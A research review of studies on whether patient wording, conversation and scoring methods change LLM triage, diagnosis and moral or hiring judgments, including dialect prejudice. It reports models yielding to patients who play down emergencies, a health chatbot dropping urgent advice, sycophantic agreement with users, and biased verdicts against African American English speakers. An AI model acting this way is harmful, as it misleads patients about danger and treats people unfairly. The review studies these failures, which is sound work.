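Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models triage patients more accurately as a conversation goes on. They used language models to generate 425 conversations between a nurse and a patient from emergency department records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each conversation has a correct level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, and chose a level. They chose again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns.

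The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on an ordered scale. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so mistaking a level 1 for a level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for a level 2. The calculation divides the average squared gap between the model's ratings and the correct ones by the average squared gap when the same ratings are paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. If the two averages are 2.4 and 4, kappa is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4.

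The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the full written record of a visit. In the generated conversations, they scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after the first four turns and between 0.33 and 0.46 after the whole conversation. No model clearly improved after the first four turns, and two got worse. The models scored higher on the clinician-written conversations but didn't clearly improve there either.

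Srirag and colleagues then altered the generated conversations to find out which turns the models relied on. The table shows the range of changes in kappa across the six models.

| Change to the conversation | After the first four turns | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening complaint removed | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Opening complaint moved to the end | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
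| Turns shuffled | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| First half of the later turns removed | About 0 | −0.01 to +0.01 |

The researchers conclude that models anchor on the opening complaint, meaning that it largely determines their judgment and later turns barely change it. The large early losses from removing the opening are weak support for this, because a model that hasn't seen the opening may not yet know what is wrong. By the end of the conversation, removing it made little difference, and for three of the six models that difference could be due to chance. Moving the opening to the end made no clear difference for any model, though we would expect one if models anchored on whatever came first. Order may still have some effect, because individual answers can change while the overall score stays the same. The evidence better supports the finding that the models gained little from reading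 more.

Clinicians gained much more. In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, three clinicians and the six models could decide at each stage whether to choose a level or read on. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored between 0.887 and 0.943, although none had more than two years of emergency experience. The models scored between 0.009 and 0.295. Waiting longer would probably not have been enough to close the gap, since the models did not improve when they had to read to the end.

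When asked to list the red flags in the turns after the opening, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet as the four other models read those turns, the typical probability they gave the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of what it had been after the opening. Part of that fall may reflect growing confidence in wrong answers they already favored. No model was tested on both tasks, so the results don't show that any one model found the red flags and still moved away from the right answer.

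This study varied whether the opening complaint was present and where it appeared, but not its register, so it doesn't show whether a mild opening has more or less influence than a plain one. It also can't show whether an opening leads a model to ask the wrong questions, because the models read finished transcripts in which someone else had asked the questions.

### Asking the right question

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, had 11 models play the triage nurse and question the same simulated patients. In ten rounds, the models drew out between 58% and 68% of the facts the patients could have given, but only 43% to 57% of the facts about medical history and medication. A simple statistical classifier predicted the recorded urgency level more accurately as the patients' answers accumulated, so the later answers added useful information.

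Gathering facts and using them were separate skills. GLM-4.7-Flash drew out the most facts, but when all the models rated the same completed conversations, it had the lowest kappa (0.05) and Claude Fable 5 had the highest (0.52). Zhu and colleagues also cite a study of more than five million emergency visits that classified about a third of the recorded levels as wrong, so the clinicians' near-perfect scores in the other experiment are surprising. The generated conversations may make the recorded level easier to guess than real ones would.

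Missing a patient's medical history can be dangerous because one fact from it can turn a minor complaint into an emergency. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a short, misspelled message and become more worrying later. They tested each case on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When one patient wrote "leg sore maybe pulled it", all three models suggested care for a strained muscle, but the patient had a swollen calf after a long ride, which can mean a blood clot. When another wrote "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

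Some first replies combined home-care advice with warning signs and questions, so they weren't entirely wrong. The greater danger is that the model never asks the decisive question. One simulated patient, who had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." That combination can be fatal. In six runs of this case, the patient answered only what the model asked. The diabetes came up in only one run before the script had the patient reveal it, even though the model was told in three of the runs to ask questions before giving advice. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognized the danger. In the calf case, by contrast, the models learned about the long ride in all six runs.

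These results suggest that an opening can influence the questions, but they come from very few conversations. The openings also differ in symptoms, not just wording, and "chest hurt" is alarming however it is phrased. A fairer comparison would open the same case once with "leg sore" and once with "leg sore maybe pulled it", though the second also adds the patient's own opinion. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) has a suitable design, in which simulated patients work from identical clinical notes and express the same facts differently, but its consultations end with a diagnosis rather than a decision about urgency.

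### Missing facts and poor expression

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to separate the effects of what patients say from those of how they say it. They adapted 85 cases from the kind of exam in which medical students interview actors. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient, and five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the doctor. The doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis. Each of the five models went through every case with 17 versions of the patient's behavior, which made 7,225 conversations. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five models.

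| Patient's behavior | Correct diagnoses | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Vague | 79.5% | +0.7 |
| Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Denies findings | 68.5% | −10.3 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 |
| Withholds facts and is incoherent | 69.2% | −9.6 |
| Invents symptoms and is incoherent | 40.9% | −37.9 |

Poor expression alone did no measurable harm. However, incoherent patients gave long answers and revealed slightly more of the relevant facts than cooperative ones did, so the models may have coped only because they still received the information. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Another result partly addresses the concern, because patients who withheld facts and spoke incoherently received about as many correct diagnoses as patients who only withheld facts. The ten-point loss therefore seems to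 come from the missing information rather than the incoherence.

How patients spoke did matter when they also invented symptoms. Incoherent speech then lowered performance by another 16 points, perhaps because it made contradictions harder for the models to detect. Asking more questions helped the models recover facts that patients had withheld, but it did little to protect against invented ones.

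A single question could still determine whether a model got the diagnosis right. In one case, a 59-year-old man had short attacks of dizziness that started when he moved his head, a pattern that is usually harmless. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only withheld facts and when he only gave false ones. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, or mini-stroke. The fifth asked whether the dizziness had started when he rolled over in bed, and diagnosed him correctly.

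None of these patients quite matches someone who writes "a bit tight", which is neither incoherent nor especially vague. Patients who deny findings come closer, but they make false statements, and someone can understate a symptom and still report every fact accurately. The models also had to name the illness, not decide how soon the patient needed care, and a mild description might affect that decision more than the diagnosis.

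### When the patient keeps pressing

Zuo and colleagues simulated patients who pressed a wrong diagnosis and slanted the emphasis but kept the facts the same, so these results are better evidence about the effect of manner. Over 1,273 exam cases, six older models lost between 7 and 39 points of accuracy. Conversation alone did little harm, since each model scored within six points of its result on the written cases when patients described the same cases evenly.

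Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the diagnosis the patient favored. If the errors had fallen at random among the three wrong options, about 33% would have matched. Exceeding 33% is weak evidence that the patients influenced the models, however, because the researchers had assigned each patient the most plausible wrong option, which the models might often have chosen anyway.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that some of the accuracy is lost during the conversation, before the final diagnosis. When the reasoning model o1-mini both questioned the patients and made the diagnosis, the patients' insistence lowered its accuracy by about two points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. When o1-mini made the diagnosis from conversations that GPT-4o had held, insistence lowered accuracy by about 12 points, from 85.2% to 72.8%. Because o1-mini made the diagnosis both times, the larger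 drop probably came from how GPT-4o handled the patients. It may have asked less useful questions or agreed with them too readily.

Patients can also start playing down a symptom after the model has given the right advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots built for WhatsApp users in India, South Africa and Kenya. The Kenyan chatbot coaches women with diabetes, some of them pregnant. Simulated users told it about an emergency, then played the emergency down over several turns. At first, the chatbot maintained its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the team changed the chatbot's instructions and the software around it, it maintained the advice in all of them.

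In one scenario, a woman reports bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy. She later suggests that sex caused it and says, "it's already stopped, surely that's fine then?" The chatbot replied that light spotting that stopped quickly was usually not a problem. The researchers describe such remarks as adding no new clinical information, but "it's already stopped" is a new fact, like "it has eased off" in the invented case. The chatbot was wrong to back down, because the woman still needed an urgent examination, but its error isn't purely an effect of wording. "Literally just a tiny amount", from another conversation about the same symptom, is closer to understatement.

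The study had no comparison group of users who kept asking without playing anything down, so persistence may explain some of the failures. Other failures came from the surrounding software, which could end a session when a user said "thanks" even though a danger was still unresolved. The two lead researchers also work for a company that offers this kind of testing. Even so, the failures are a good reason to test whole conversations, because the chatbots' first replies were correct and a test of those alone would have missed the problem.

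## Why do studies disagree about the size of the effect?

Gourabathina and colleagues found that adding a few words that changed the tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points. Yet when Xia rewrote whole patient histories in much stronger styles, the accuracy of five current models varied by less than three points. Wording may matter less for some models and questions. But the way researchers score answers can also create an apparent effect of wording, hide a real one, or reverse its direction.

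### A large study that found almost nothing

Xia drew 400 real cases from the outpatient and emergency records of a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The cases covered 35 common conditions in seven specialties, and 93 were emergency visits. Each case appeared in six registers, including neutral record prose and high anxiety, and in both Chinese and English, for a total of 4,800 messages. Eight models answered each message three times, which gave 115,200 answers.

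The rewrites added much more than an occasional "really". In English, the typical polite version was 814 characters, compared with 417 for the neutral one. The models had to name the most likely diagnosis, list up to three alternatives, recommend next steps and list any red flags that called for urgent care. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of the leading diagnosis across the six registers.

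| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 93.9–95.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 92.2–94.3% |

Accuracy can stay steady across registers even when individual answers change, because new errors can offset corrections. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong at most about 2% of the time in any register, so switching register could have changed whether its answer was right in at most about 4% of cases.

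### How to show that an effect is absent

A study may find no statistically significant difference just because it was too small to detect one. The trial of doctors' questions therefore couldn't show that "anything else?" is useless. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

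An equivalence test offers better evidence that an effect is negligible. Researchers choose in advance a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Let *d* be the observed difference, *s* its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and *m* the margin. In a large sample, the researchers can treat the effect as negligible if (*d* + *m*)/*s* and (*m* − *d*)/*s* are both above about 1.645. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −*m* and *m*.

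Xia applied this reasoning to a score for how similar two answers are. When a model answered the same message twice, its answers scored 0.640 on average. When one message was neutral and the other anxious, the score was 0.016 lower (95% interval: 0.005 to 0.027 lower), which implies a standard error of about 0.0056. With the chosen margin of 0.05, the two ratios are about 6 and 12, so the result passes easily. The other four registers passed too.

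An effect can be real but too small to matter. Lakens lists this as one of four possible outcomes, and it fits the results for politeness, anxiety and dialect, whose intervals all exclude zero. All five differences are negative, so a change of register probably does alter the answers slightly more than a rerun does. Xia instead attributes the differences to random fluctuation, partly on the grounds that they seem to have no consistent direction.

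The accuracy results are less conclusive for Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol. In five comparisons involving these models, the 95% interval extended past the three-point margin by up to 1.83 points, so the data don't rule out a difference of nearly five points. Xia suggests judging these results by the size of the observed differences, none of which exceeded 2.67 points. Doing so gives up the main advantage of setting a margin, and it would be more accurate to call the five comparisons unresolved.

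*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes this distinction in an analysis of a test for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. One change to the test moved a small model's free-form answers by 0.7 points, and the data ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points. The researchers call this a confirmed null. On multiple-choice questions, the shift was 7.8 points with a margin of 15.2, which they call unresolved.

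### Facts that only seemed to disappear

Xia also analyzed the answers in a way that produced a large effect of register, then argued that the effect was false. Researchers often check whether a model has kept the facts of a case by searching its answer for keywords from a list, and Xia used each case's fact anchors as the keywords. By this measure, the five leading models kept 37.1% of the facts from the neutral messages and 30.3% from the low-education ones. The loss of 6.85 points was highly significant (p < 0.0001), and Xia notes that it could have supported a paper reporting that register matters.

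Most of the loss came from the main symptom, whose retention fell from 40.4% to 10.7%, while retention of the accompanying symptoms hardly changed. The list used clinical terms such as "retrosternal crushing pain" (pain behind the breastbone). When a patient wrote of a heavy pressure in the chest, the models tended to use the same wording, so the search found no match. Similarly, a search for "diaphoresis" would miss a warning about sweating in a model's reply to the invented 54-year-old.

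Two checks support this explanation. The high-health-literacy messages were about 41% longer than the neutral ones but used precise medical terms, and they showed no loss. Message length also had almost no relation to how many keywords the search found. A bigger sample would only have made the false loss look more certain.

The models' repetition of patients' words may not explain everything, though. Retention of the time of onset fell by five points and retention of important negatives by four, and Xia doesn't report checking whether the answers expressed those facts in other words.

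### What the study can and cannot rule out

Xia calls the main similarity score "semantic", but it compares words. It is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For Chinese, it uses pairs of neighboring characters instead of words. The English version ignores words of fewer than three letters, so "Emergency care needed" and "No emergency care needed" would get a perfect score of 1. A change of vocabulary lowers the score even when the advice stays the same. The score is therefore a poor test of whether two answers give the same advice, although it is a fairly strict test of whether they use the same words.

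We can't learn much about advice from the margin either. Xia chose 0.05 because it is about three times 0.015, the width of the confidence interval around the average score for repeated answers. Xia describes this as three times the models' own random variation, but the width measures how precisely the study estimated the average, not how much the answers varied, and it would shrink with more cases. It also has no connection to patients' safety.

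An average can also hide a few large changes. Suppose anxious wording had no effect on 19 of every 20 answers and lowered the similarity of the twentieth by 0.3. The average would fall by 0.015, which is close to what Xia found. A review of individual cases makes large hidden changes less likely for one model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Its leading diagnosis changed in 22 of 400 cases when it was given the low-education versions instead of the neutral ones, and only in matters of detail. But that review didn't cover the anxious messages or the other models.

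The study's greatest limitation for triage is that it measured diagnosis. A model can recognize a probable heart attack in both versions of a message and still convey less urgency in one of them. The red flags and recommended next steps were closest to triage advice, but Xia didn't check whether they were correct and only included their words in the similarity score.

The messages were also easier to diagnose than most that people send to chatbots. Each one came with the hospital department and the type of visit, so a model reading about a tight chest in a cardiology case already had a strong clue. Xia limits the conclusion to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information. The six registers did not include understatement. The polite register, with its apologies and hedges, resembles the apologetic message in the invented case, and it is reassuring that such messages rarely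 changed the diagnosis.

### Is conversation the reason?

According to Xia, the results conflict with those of earlier studies because a patient's manner can affect which facts the model learns in a conversation, but not in a single message that already contains them all. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gourabathina and colleagues found effects of tone in single written messages.

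Xia's results for weaker models count against the explanations that newer models are steadier or that the cases were too easy for any wording to cause a mistake. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored between 63.2% and 65.6% across the registers, so its accuracy could have fallen a long way but stayed about the same. Xia sets this model aside because its leading diagnosis was the same in all three runs only 27% of the time. But that noise should largely average out over 400 cases, so the steady average is still informative.

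Even fairly recent models that receive a single message can change their treatment decisions when the wording changes. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Doctors often find it hard to decide whether to operate on an aneurysm or watch it. The models read each case as a clinician's summary, as a neutral account in the patient's voice, and as the same account with an added line expressing anxiety about either having treatment or going without it. Each model answered every version five times, and the study used the majority answer.

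Between 78% and 97% of the definite recommendations stayed the same from one version to another, but some of the changes went almost entirely in one direction, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. When patients said that treatment made them anxious, Claude switched from recommending it to declining to commit in ten cases, and never did the reverse. When only the voice changed, from the clinician's to the patient's, Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and added none.

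Claude's change may be reasonable, since a fear of surgery is relevant to whether someone should have it, but Gemini's is harder to justify. Narayan and colleagues also report that anxiety moved recommendations away from the specialists' decision more often than towards it, by 18 to 10. But the models already agreed with the specialists in most cases, so even random changes would mostly have moved recommendations away from the specialists' decisions.

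The kind of question may therefore matter more than the age of the model. A diagnosis depends mainly on the facts, while a decision about care also depends on how much risk to accept, which a patient's tone might affect. The internists who watched the theatrical actress reached final estimates of disease similar to those of the other internists, but made different recommendations. The models in *BayesBench* could often identify a patient who was playing symptoms down, but didn't reliably correct for this when judging urgency.

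The studies may also disagree partly because one controlled its rewrites more carefully. Xia rejected any rewrite that departed from a list of facts, called fact anchors. The GPT-4o rewrites in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment were made without such a list, and several models lost accuracy even when only the patient's gender changed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same models for both a diagnosis and a level of urgency, on the same cases, in single messages and in conversation.

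### A letter or a paragraph

The form of the answer can determine whether patients' own wording appears to help or harm. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters without waiting for answers to any questions it asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, mostly twice each, and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. The models read either the original structured text or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and replied with either a letter or prose. Two other models then read each prose reply and assigned it a letter. The table shows how often the letters were correct.

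| | Answer includes a letter | Answer in prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Using the same models, cases and two wordings, researchers who asked only for letters would conclude that patients' wording makes models 2.6 points more accurate, while researchers who allowed only prose would conclude that it makes them 1.9 points less accurate. The clearest difference in the table is for the patient's wording, where models were 5.7 points more accurate with letters than with prose. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.2-point difference for the original wording could easily be.

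Measuring an effect this small requires careful rewriting. The researchers replaced eight of the 60 rewrites because they failed the clinician's check. One of the eight described ketoacidosis with test results, one of the four vignettes on which the original study's emergency rate is based. Without the check, about 13% of the comparisons would have mixed a change of wording with a change of substance, more than enough to hide a difference of two or three points.

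The form of the answer mattered more for those four emergencies. The table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department. Where there are two numbers, the two judging models gave different counts.

| Emergency | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 12 | 3 or 6 |
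| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 21% | 50% |

The 52% that the original study reported for ChatGPT Health covers 16 variants of each vignette, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%. On the four versions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one, roughly in line with the other models. The table covers only two illnesses, and one disputed asthma case accounts for all the under-triage in both letter columns.

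### Advice that depends on the next message

When the models answered in prose, they often gave advice that depended on something they didn't know. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, they typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. So they often chose level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the advice was to be seen the same day. Every answer they scored as under-triage received a C.

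About 60% of all the prose answers said that whether the patient needed more urgent care depended on missing information, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these answers by searching for keywords, so the figures are approximate. The figures suggest that a test with one message often scores the start of a conversation as though it were the final advice.

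Some conditions, however, have already been met. If a model told the invented 54-year-old to call an ambulance "if the tightness lasts more than 15 minutes", the advice would amount to calling now, because the tightness has already lasted 40. A judge would record under-triage unless they noticed this. But a frightened patient might miss it too, so the model should plainly say to call now.

The scoring step probably doesn't explain the whole gap between prose answers and letter answers. The researchers describe the advice as identical in both forms, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the models answered separately in each. A model that must choose a letter may choose the emergency department when, in prose, it would have told the patient to check their ketones first. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers could have several judges score the same prose answers under different rules.

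A physician reviewed a sample of 23 difficult answers and rated 20 as safe. The physician's own choice of urgency matched the benchmark's accepted answer in fewer than half of those cases, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between doctors. One physician and 23 answers are too few to show that the models' advice is safe.

### Withdrawing a general claim

An earlier version of the same replication had concluded that natural messages improve triage. In its 17 scenarios, models that read patient-style messages and answered in prose were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.6% when they had to choose a letter. The contrast was especially large in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models chose emergency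 care every time in both formats.

In the later experiment, patient-style messages with prose answers scored 3.1 points lower than the original prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage does not generally hold. They point out that the first experiment changed several things at once. Some of its patient messages left out measurements, and the natural condition removed both the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the required letter. They also changed the wording of the paper's title from format "drives" triage failure to format "shapes" the measured failure.

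The form of the answer mattered in both experiments, though its effect changed direction. The researchers' separate analysis of open-weight models suggests that the format acts mainly when a model produces its answer, not when it reads the case. The effect also varies between models. Marimuthu and colleagues found that a structured prompt lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 7B by 20.5% and raised that of Mistral 7B by 15.4%.

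### When the scoring method creates the instability

Scoring can also distort tests outside medicine. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of models' reputation for sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. They scored the answers by each benchmark's usual automatic rules, if it had any, and also had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

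For the multiple-choice questions, the automatic rule compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the available options and ignored its actual reply. This works if the reply starts with an option. But one template had an instruction to reply with a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", and a model that follows this instruction will put most of its probability on "I". The small probabilities left for the options may be a poor guide to which one it would choose.

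Under the automatic rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates on a set of school science questions. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 28 points under that rule to about half a point when a language model judged the replies. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means an identical order).

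This stability probably did not come from the judge. A second judging model gave similar results, and both the spread and the rankings stayed steady on a mathematics benchmark whose automatic scoring rule could recognize equivalent expressions. Newer models were not the reason either, since better scoring also reduced the spread for Llama 2 from 14 points to about 2.

A judging model helped here because each question had one correct answer, which the judge only had to recognize in different words. In the triage experiment, the judges had to fit conditional advice into four levels, which discarded part of the advice. So neither letters nor prose always gives the more accurate result.

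Even with good scoring, individual answers could change while the average stayed nearly the same. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the school science questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was only 52%, perhaps because a small model often has to guess at them. Its answers to the other 48% switched between right and wrong at least once. These templates changed only the instructions and the answer format, so the results don't show how models would respond to a patient who writes "a bit tight".

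## Does wording change model judgments outside medicine?

People also ask language models about job offers, legal rights and quarrels with their partners, and some companies use models to screen applicants. Wording affects these judgments too, but the size of the effect varies widely. Polite phrasing barely changes how well models answer exam questions, while a stigmatized dialect can change a model's judgment of whether someone is worth hiring.

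### Dialect

The best-known experiment compares Standard American English with African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers paired 2,019 AAE tweets with standard translations. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race.

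The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models favored conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. A remark about bad dreams isn't evidence of guilt in either dialect, so the difference is unjustified. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These percentages combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in topic as well as dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both sets.

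Newer models show the same prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

| Judgment | Average change (points) | Models that changed in this direction |
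|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

A model that says a text in AAE doesn't sound professional may be repeating a common prejudice about AAE, since that question is partly about wording. A 30-point drop on whether to hire the writer is much harder to excuse, because that question is about the person. The texts may exaggerate the gap, though, because Törnberg added AAE features to them systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more such features produce stronger stereotypes. Wording also affects whether a model judges a request to be harmful.

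All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. An auditor who only swapped names would have concluded that these models favor Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discriminating by name, which outsiders can easily test for, but have paid less attention to dialect.

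The gap also depends on whether the model rates the texts separately or together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate versions of the same tweets in two dialects for traits such as politeness and intelligence. When a model saw one tweet at a time, most differences between the dialects were small or moderate. They grew when it saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This could matter for a system that ranks patients by comparing their messages. But patients have different illnesses, whereas the two tweets had the same meaning, so the model had little except dialect to base different ratings on.

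Translation can change the meaning of a text as well as its dialect. To control for this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated posts from African American English into standard English and back, and kept only those to which a model gave the same sentiment label before and after the round trip. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still got a different label in standard English. The standard version might sometimes have lost a nuance that the translation back happened to restore, but this is still a better control than Gourabathina and colleagues had for their tone rewrites.

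### Clues to who is asking

People also reveal things about themselves in subtler ways than dialect. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. One question was whether a landlord in Seattle could legally raise the rent without notice. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, then answered yes or no, or gave a number for salary questions. Because the questions were identical, differences in each model's answers had to come from the earlier conversation or from chance.

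Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a government benefit, although gender did not affect eligibility. Llama 3 gave legally favorable answers to women more often than to men. The models also recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications.

In some of the fields tested, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers depending on whether the user was Black or white, or a woman or a man. But the differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. For yes-or-no questions, the average differences between genders and ethnic groups were mostly about 0.1 or less in log-odds. A difference of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations, a study can detect differences that few users would notice. Kearney and colleagues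 also chose the legal and medical questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are probably easiest to shift.

The way people talked may not have caused these differences, despite the paper's title. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity outright, and many were discussing their values or a controversial subject. As when models guessed patients' gender from their messages, it is hard to separate the effect of a perceived identity from the effect of whatever suggested it.

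### Saying no to both questions

Suppose you're on an important call and your roommate needs help. Should you leave the call? Should you stay on the call instead of helping? Anyone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often do this. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 moral dilemmas, some based on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Reversing the question in the Reddit dilemmas shifted people's answers by 4.6 points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

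The models also favored doing nothing. When helping others required no action, they chose to help 99.25% of the time, compared with about half the time when it required action. People chose to help about half the time in both cases. This bias isn't purely an effect of wording, because leaving a call in order to help someone is a different situation from missing a call in order to keep helping them.

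A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the action, but it may also favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to label changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten more recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. Let *p* be the chance that a model supports an action when support requires a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and *q* the chance when support requires a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then *p* + *q* − 1 measures the model's view of the action, and *p* − *q* measures its bias towards "yes". A model that says "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and "no" to the second 80% of the time has a view of 0 and a bias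 of −0.6, which means it is neutral about the action but strongly inclined to say "no".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had a pull of −0.91, close to the maximum, although some data for this estimate were missing. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of it and the order of the options for the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of only −0.08, so a test that only reversed the question would have found it almost unbiased. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

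These effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it clearly favored one option. They were also much weaker when models answered in their own words. In 97.5% of these answers, the model committed to one of the two actions, and the two judging models always agreed on which one. Prose answers are easier to score here than in triage because a judge only has to identify which of two actions the model chose.

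### Retelling a quarrel

Changing who tells a story may alter a model's verdict more than changing small details does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. For some posts, the researchers also changed the instructions but not the story.

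| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as dropping a sentence | 7.5% |
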